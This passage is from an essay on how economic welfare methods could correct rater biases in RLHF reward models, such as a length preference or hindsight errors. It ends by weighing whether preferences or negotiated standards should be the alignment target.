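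### Four methods from economics

Bernheim and Rangel ask evaluators to declare a welfare-relevant domain. For a reward model, this would mean publishing which comparisons count as evidence of what people want. Developers could exclude, for example, pairs of answers that differ greatly in length, or ratings made too quickly for anyone to have read both answers.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a softer version, which gives a lower β to comparisons that bias has probably affected, so that they count for less. Suppose we collect equal numbers of comparisons at trimmed and full length, and answer A beats answer B 62% of the time when we trim both to the same length but loses 62% of the time at full length. If we give both sets the same β, the answers tie. If we set β to 1 for the trimmed pairs and 0.1 for the full-length ones, A leads by about 0.44,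 close to the true lead of 0.5.

This works only because we have some comparisons without the bias. If we had only the full-length pairs, lowering β to 0.1 would make things worse. The model would estimate that B is better by 5, because a 62% preference among such unreliable raters implies a gap that large. We also have to decide beforehand that length is a bias. *From Weights to Words* (2026) suggests involving the user in such decisions by describing her inferred preferences in plain language that she can edit. For example, she could delete "prefers longer answers" if she disagrees with it. The paper's two experiments, on moral dilemmas and films, had about 450 participants each.

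Researchers have also tried to correct raters' misunderstandings, which Bernheim would call characterization failures. Suppose a shopping assistant wrongly tells a customer that a laptop has the port she needs. She rates the conversation highly, then discovers the problem when the laptop arrives. In *RLHS* (2025), the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing a simulation of what happens next. Systems trained this way served users' underlying interests better than systems trained on immediate feedback, although the comparison used AI-generated feedback in place of people's.

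Hindsight can also mislead raters, who may mark down good advice that happened to turn out badly. Asking them factual questions about the answers would be simpler, but in the 2026 comparison of diagnostic methods, people who passed such tests still made many mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) also cites evidence that people sometimes form a preference only when someone asks for it. If so, a rater can understand both answers perfectly and still have had no settled preference between them before being asked.

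Incomplete rankings are harder to apply to preference learning. Raters who follow the logit rule will eventually pick every answer over every other, so the unambiguous choice relation P\* would rank nothing. Developers could instead count answer A as better than answer B only if raters pick A in at least, say, 90% of comparisons, in every group of raters and under every screen layout. But any such threshold depends on an assumption about how often people choose by mistake.

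Some existing methods preserve part of the disagreement among raters. Brodkey and colleagues describe two of them. One predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. The other learns several reward functions, so that the share of functions favoring an answer matches the share of raters who favor it. Krishnamurthy's sets of utility functions for radars are closer to what economists have in mind. A chatbot still has to respond when its ranking is incomplete, so it would need a further rule, such as asking the user which kind of answer she wants.

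The remaining idea is to report what the data imply under several models of error. Suppose the earlier example, with the long answer B and the short answer A, also includes a short answer C that is worse than A by 1. The true order is A, B, C if length only biases people's choices, and B, A, C if length makes an answer better. C comes last in both orders, so a developer could safely train the chatbot to avoid it, and would know that the choice between A and B depends on a judgment about length.

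For reward models this is still mostly a proposal. Brodkey and colleagues come close by repeating their experiments at five levels of noise, and their method had the lowest distortion of the trained methods at each level. But these tests vary only how noisy the raters are, not whether they favor something irrelevant. A table of results with and without a length correction would take little work to produce, and readers would learn more from it than from another 10,000 comparisons.

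### Is preference the right target?

All these repairs assume that a chatbot should give people what they prefer, once we have measured it properly. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that some values may have no common scale, in which case no utility function can represent them. They would rather align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

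We already judge many professionals by standards other than whether they give people what they want. A good doctor won't prescribe antibiotics for a cold even if the patient wants them, and a good accountant reports the actual profit even if her client hoped for a different figure. Similarly, an invalid proof is still invalid if raters prefer it for its elegance, and we don't need a theory of welfare to determine that.

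RLHF already mixes preferences with standards, since developers often ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or honest, not just which they like. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) criticizes these criteria and argues that the method is far from sufficient for safe or ethical AI. But standards make some mistakes easier to detect, because we can check whether an answer is honest without knowing what the rater wants. Helpfulness is harder to check, because whether an answer helps someone depends partly on her aims.

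People would also disagree about the standards. To settle on a role for a chatbot, they would have to vote, bargain or defer to someone, and their votes could be ill-informed, inconsistent or sensitive to how the question was framed. The proposal moves the problem from millions of small choices between answers to a few large choices between rules, which people can think harder about and debate in public. But anyone who relies on the outcome is still inferring what people value from what they chose.
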